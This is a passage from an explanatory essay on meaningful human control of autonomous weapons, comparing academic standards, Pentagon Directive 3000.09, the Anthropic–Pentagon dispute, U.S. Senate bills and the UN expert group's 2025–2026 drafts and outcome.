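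Sharkey's ideal is the first level, in which a person knows what is happening around the target, has time to consider whether the attack is necessary, and can quickly suspend it. He would accept the second if the person really thought about each target on the list. He rejects the third because of automation bias. At the fourth, the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, although soldiers must by law presume that a person is a civilian if they are in doubt.

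A weapon at any of the first three levels can be semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition, so Sharkey would reject some weapons that have an operator in the loop. But his levels mostly describe how work is divided between the operator and the software, which is an imperfect guide to how well people judge. No software recommended the convoy in Uruzgan as a target, and the people watching it still mistook civilians for fighters. An operator at the third level with half an hour and the original video might well judge better than they did.

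Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who both worked on Pentagon policy for these weapons, proposed a more permissive standard in a 2015 primer on meaningful human control. Under their standard, people must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, must give people effective control over its use.

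This standard doesn't require anyone to watch the weapon after launch. A crew that identifies a warship and fires a homing missile at it can meet all three elements, even if the missile can't be recalled afterward. That makes the standard realistic, but it is mainly about lawfulness. It doesn't account for a decision like that of Emilio Lussu, who knew he could lawfully shoot the Austrian officer but found that he didn't want to.

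The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a different approach in 2018. They started from theories of free will, which ask when people control their own actions, and applied them to systems made up of people and machines. Such a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
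- *Tracing*: what the system does can be traced to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects.

If a commander would call off a strike when a child came near the target, a munition that flies on regardless fails the tracking condition, however carefully the operator chose the target. A working radio link or software that recognised the child and turned the munition away could solve the problem. Tracing fails if the officer who launches the munition has no idea how often it mistakes tractors for rocket launchers, and the engineers who do know had no say in its use.

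On this account, an operator is not always necessary, because a machine could meet both conditions unsupervised if it held fire whenever its commander would have wanted it to. Having an operator is also not enough, since someone who approves targets without understanding the software does not help meet the tracing condition. Tracking is limited, though, because a machine can respond only to reasons that somebody has built into it, whereas Lussu's reason for sparing the officer arose only when he saw him light the cigarette.

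All three standards are about control, which a bad person can have too, as the Russian drone operators in Kherson did.

### A test for real control

These standards, and the failures of actual operators, suggest five things to check:

1. **Information.** Can the operator examine the evidence, including how old it is, or only the software's conclusion?
2. **Time.** Is there enough time to look for a reason not to attack?
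3. **Authority to refuse.** Can the operator say no, or stop an attack that has begun, without being punished for an honest doubt?
4. **Training.** Does the operator know when the software tends to be wrong, and has the operator practised disagreeing with it?
5. **Records.** Could an investigator later find out what the operator saw, what the software recommended, and how long the decision took?

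The first four determine whether the operator can judge. An army needs records to know whether its operators are judging at all, though records cannot help an operator in the moment. The army could test operators' attention by occasionally inserting a false target into training runs, much as airport X-ray machines show screeners fake images of weapons.

How much an operator needs for real control depends on the target. The operator needs much more when the target is the man on the motorcycle than when it is an incoming missile.

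A fixed minimum is therefore difficult to set. One proposal would give an operator at least five seconds for each decision. This would prevent the fastest reflexive approvals, but it is too short when people may die by mistake. An operator could still get through 1,000 targets in 83 minutes, and the 20-second checks that +972 reported for Lavender would easily meet the minimum. The same minimum is too long when a machine most needs to be fast, because it would use up all the time left to stop a missile that is five seconds from a ship.

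A limit on how many targets one operator may review in an hour would probably work better, at least for attacks on people. At 30 an hour, the operator would have an average of two minutes per target and could spend ten on a hard case by spending less on the easy ones. The limit would also put the duty on the commander, who controls the workload, instead of on an operator who is trying to keep up.

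### What the Pentagon requires

Directive 3000.09 requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this does not mean a human in the loop, though many people, including some senior officers, believe it does. His Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, and he says it left out the words "human in the loop" on purpose.

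Horowitz uses "human judgement" to mean an informed human decision before force is used, made by someone who is accountable for it. The decision can come well before the strike. He imagines a missile with AI targeting in an air battle where radio links don't work. A commander authorises the use of force, and an operator launches the missile, which then switches on its seeker, looks for a target and destroys it. Nobody can overrule it after launch. He thinks this involves as much human judgement as firing a radar-guided missile today, and that "the seeker used to identify the target is now smarter".

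That may be true of the first such missile, but a smarter seeker also lets an army launch into a larger area while knowing less about what is there, because the missile can do more of the searching. A single human decision then covers more places and more time, and the person who made it is less likely to have known enough about what the missile would find.

Horowitz says autonomy is easier to justify where the battlefield is "cleaner". He expects it to be easier to show that a weapon can recognise enemy ships and planes than to show that it can decide whether a person is a combatant, and he thinks an autonomous tank would probably need a lot of human oversight. But this is his judgement about what would pass a review, and the directive itself does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

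The policy requires senior officials to review some autonomous weapons two extra times, once before formal development and again before fielding. Research, experiments and prototypes need neither review. Weapons that defend ships and bases are exempt, as are non-lethal ones. Semi-autonomous weapons have to pass tests like other weapons but do not normally need the extra reviews. A drone whose operator approves a target every five seconds could therefore face less scrutiny than one with no operator.

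The directive satisfies some parts of the test better than others. It requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on what the system is doing, adequate training, and technology that the relevant staff can audit. It doesn't specify how much time an operator should have for a decision, and it gives operators no authority to refuse a strike beyond their ordinary duty to refuse unlawful orders.

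American officials have consistently opposed the phrase "meaningful human control". Horowitz says it implies a level of supervision that many existing guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones. But the elements he and Scharre set out in 2015 do not require that level of supervision, so the disagreement is partly about wording. The more serious difference is over who decides whether the control was good enough. The American standard of "appropriate" human judgement sensibly allows a ship's gun and a tank to need different amounts of judgement, but it lets the Pentagon decide what is appropriate and gives outsiders little basis for saying that the Pentagon was wrong.

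The White House's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. No revised text was public by early December, so nobody outside the government can tell whether the Pentagon has kept, defined or dropped the phrase.

### Anthropic's refusal

The difference between lawful use and human control was central to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026. Anthropic supplied its AI model, Claude, on terms that excluded fully autonomous weapons and the mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

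Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused in February, and his objection to autonomous weapons was practical. He wrote that they might one day be critical to national defence, but today's most advanced AI was not reliable enough to run them and would endanger American troops and civilians. He also doubted the weapons could exercise the judgement of professional soldiers, and said the necessary safeguards did not exist. Anthropic had offered to help with research to make such systems more reliable.

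The Pentagon said it had no interest in the uses that Anthropic feared, but objected to a private company deciding what the armed forces may do within the law. This concern is reasonable, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander needs to know before an operation whether the software will work. But a company is also entitled to say that its product is unfit for a particular job, just as a tyre maker might say that its truck tyres are unfit for a jet.

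President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms it associates with foreign adversaries. Anthropic challenged the decision in court.

The Pentagon's own directive permits fully autonomous weapons, so a right to all lawful uses would have included them. If the Pentagon had no plans for such weapons, however, accepting the restriction would have made little difference to it at the time. OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon and published a clause that bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive requires human judgement but not a human in the loop, so this clause may exclude very little.

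Anthropic's restriction applied only to weapons without an operator, so it might not have covered a program that recommended a school as a target to someone who then approved it. A supplier's terms are also a weak safeguard, because the customer can go to another supplier.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could settle the matter by law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules for autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules mostly follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted them.

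The draft would write the directive's phrase about human judgement into law, along with its reviews, and explain what the phrase involves. Weapons would have to:

- allow human operators to supervise them;
- include a way to intervene or end an attack;
- have a fail-safe that lets people take manual control;
- give the people in charge adequate data to monitor them;
- keep records of how they selected targets.

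The draft would also ban using AI or autonomy for a decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It otherwise mostly favours autonomy and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The effect of requiring a power to intervene depends on how long that power must last. If someone must be able to stop the weapon until impact, the missile in Horowitz's example would be illegal, and so would many fire-and-forget missiles that armies already use. If the power can end at launch, the requirement adds little to the directive.

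The draft's most useful provision may be a less conspicuous one that would require the Pentagon to keep a central store of data on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Data on near misses could show which interfaces help operators catch a machine's mistakes and, unlike inquiries into disasters, how often operators catch them. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to check that weapons work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, but the Pentagon had asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

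On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version of the defence bill negotiated with the House. The June provisions will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that becomes law.

Senator Adam Schiff's separate bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or HALO Act, focuses more on the operator. Its design rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons as well as autonomous ones if they use AI to recommend, rank or attack targets. The operator's screen would have to show clearly which tasks belong to the person and which to the machine. It would also have to report, in real time or close to it, on the quality and sufficiency of the data behind the machine's output.

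That last requirement might have helped at Minab, if an outdated record was to blame and the screen had shown the record's age. But the software that reportedly recommended the target was separate from the missiles, and the design rules would cover it only if it counted as part of the weapon.

The HALO Act would require records of the target data, the machine's logic and the operator's actions, detailed enough to review the attack afterwards. It would also require training material that operators and commanders review every quarter, which partly answers Schwarz's concern that frequent updates make an operator's experience out of date. Its design rules set no minimum time for a decision. Operators would have a clear procedure for shutting the weapon down, which is different from being allowed to refuse an order to use it.

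The bill would hold a "designated commander" accountable for each attack or class of attacks, however much the AI had contributed. This is the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon, who could be a general several levels above the crew. The relatives of the dead would know who was responsible, as Sparrow wants. But a general who is formally responsible for thousands of strikes may know nothing about any of them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a person who understands what the system is doing, and a less senior officer would often meet it better.

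The designated commander would also have to review any attack on a target that nobody had authorised. If the designated commander meant the most senior officer, commanders would either wait a long time or give the machine very broad permissions in advance.

The bill also covers drones that lose their radio link. They could not go on to select and attack individual targets, groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator had not already selected. This appears to ban autonomous hunting once the link is lost, but it could also allow an operator to select a whole class beforehand, such as tanks, and leave the drone to search for them alone. Elsewhere the bill specifies that a type of tank is not a specific target group, so its drafters understood the difference. They should say which reading they meant.

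### The UN draft

The December 2025 draft from the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons (the GGE on LAWS) calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and lists measures that governments should take to ensure it. Under these measures, a person must assess the legal obligations. Those responsible for a weapon must be able to anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon must not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, including by learning as it operates.

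Governments should also train operators, give them interfaces they can understand, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". People should be able to deactivate a weapon in time, "and/or" the weapon should be able to destroy or disable itself. The "or" allows a weapon that nobody can deactivate in time, as long as it can destroy or disable itself.

These measures apply only to weapons that identify, select and attack targets without a human operator's intervention. The draft doesn't say how much intervention is enough to take a weapon outside its scope. A government could add an operator who approves each target in a few seconds and argue that the weapon was no longer autonomous. The weapon would then be exempt from the rules about training, interfaces and automation bias, even though automation bias matters most when an operator works this way.

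| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act's design rules | UN draft, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, but usually without the extra senior reviews | Yes, if they use AI for targeting | No |
| Information | Understandable controls and feedback | The same, plus the quality of the data | Understandable interfaces |
| Time to decide | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
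| Right to refuse a lawful strike | None | None | None |
| Training | Required | Required, with quarterly reviews | Governments should provide it |
| Records | Technology that staff can audit | Target data, machine logic and operator's actions | Investigation and reporting of incidents |

Governments have been readiest to promise the measures that interfere least with how they fight. Screens, manuals and records cost money, but they do not slow an attack. Time and the right to refuse are missing from the rules because giving operators more time would reduce the number of targets an army could hit, and a right to refuse would weaken a commander's authority.

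Campaigners and the Red Cross think the UN text is too weak even for autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objects that the text requires human control but does not clearly ban weapons that lack it. It also objects that the drafters removed a requirement for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible. By July 2026 the draft again included a similarly worded requirement.

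The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomes the July draft as a basis for a treaty but asks for two additions. The organization does not want to ban all autonomous weapons.

The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them. This ban would cover a drone that recognises soldiers by detecting a weapon.

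The second would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, radars and missiles. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how someone is using them. A bus that carried troops in the morning may be carrying commuters by the afternoon, and a weapon programmed to attack it in the morning could still destroy it. A tank remains a military object, so the rule sensibly allows an operator to judge it a target in advance, because that judgement is likely to stay correct.

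Neither addition would help someone whom an operator approves as a target after a glance at the screen. The Red Cross's proposals cover weapons that have no operator, and leave the quality of an operator's judgement to general duties under the law of war.

### What governments agreed in November 2026

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The chair called it "a monumental result", according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria's delegate was more critical and said a few delegations had insisted on deletions and fundamental changes at the last minute.

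States that agreed on the words also disagreed about what they meant. Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the report was adopted, Turkey stated for the record that "control and human judgment" set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control. Russia said that human control was important but that each country should decide what form it takes, which would make it hard for a government to fail the standard.

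The report then went to a review conference of the 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the talks take place. Supporters of a binding agreement had good reason to hope. Schwarz and Dorsey note that 156 states had voted in November 2025 for a UN General Assembly resolution on the dangers of these weapons. During the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

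But the convention works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), who supports a treaty and criticises the outcome, describes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* how the text shrank during the final night. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the proposal was to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

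The expert group will work on that instrument in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing law of war was enough. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

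The public seems closer to the campaigners, though its views are not fixed. In an Ipsos poll across 28 countries, which Stop Killer Robots published in 2021, 61% opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons and 21% supported it. Horowitz found in a 2016 study that Americans became more willing to support developing them if they thought other countries or armed groups were doing so. Many more people have now heard that Russia uses such weapons, so the 2021 poll may overstate today's opposition.

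Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules will have to seek them outside the convention. Governments negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions that way, but neither the United States nor Russia has joined either one. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could have stronger rules than anything Russia would accept in Geneva, but it would not apply to Russia's drones in Ukraine.
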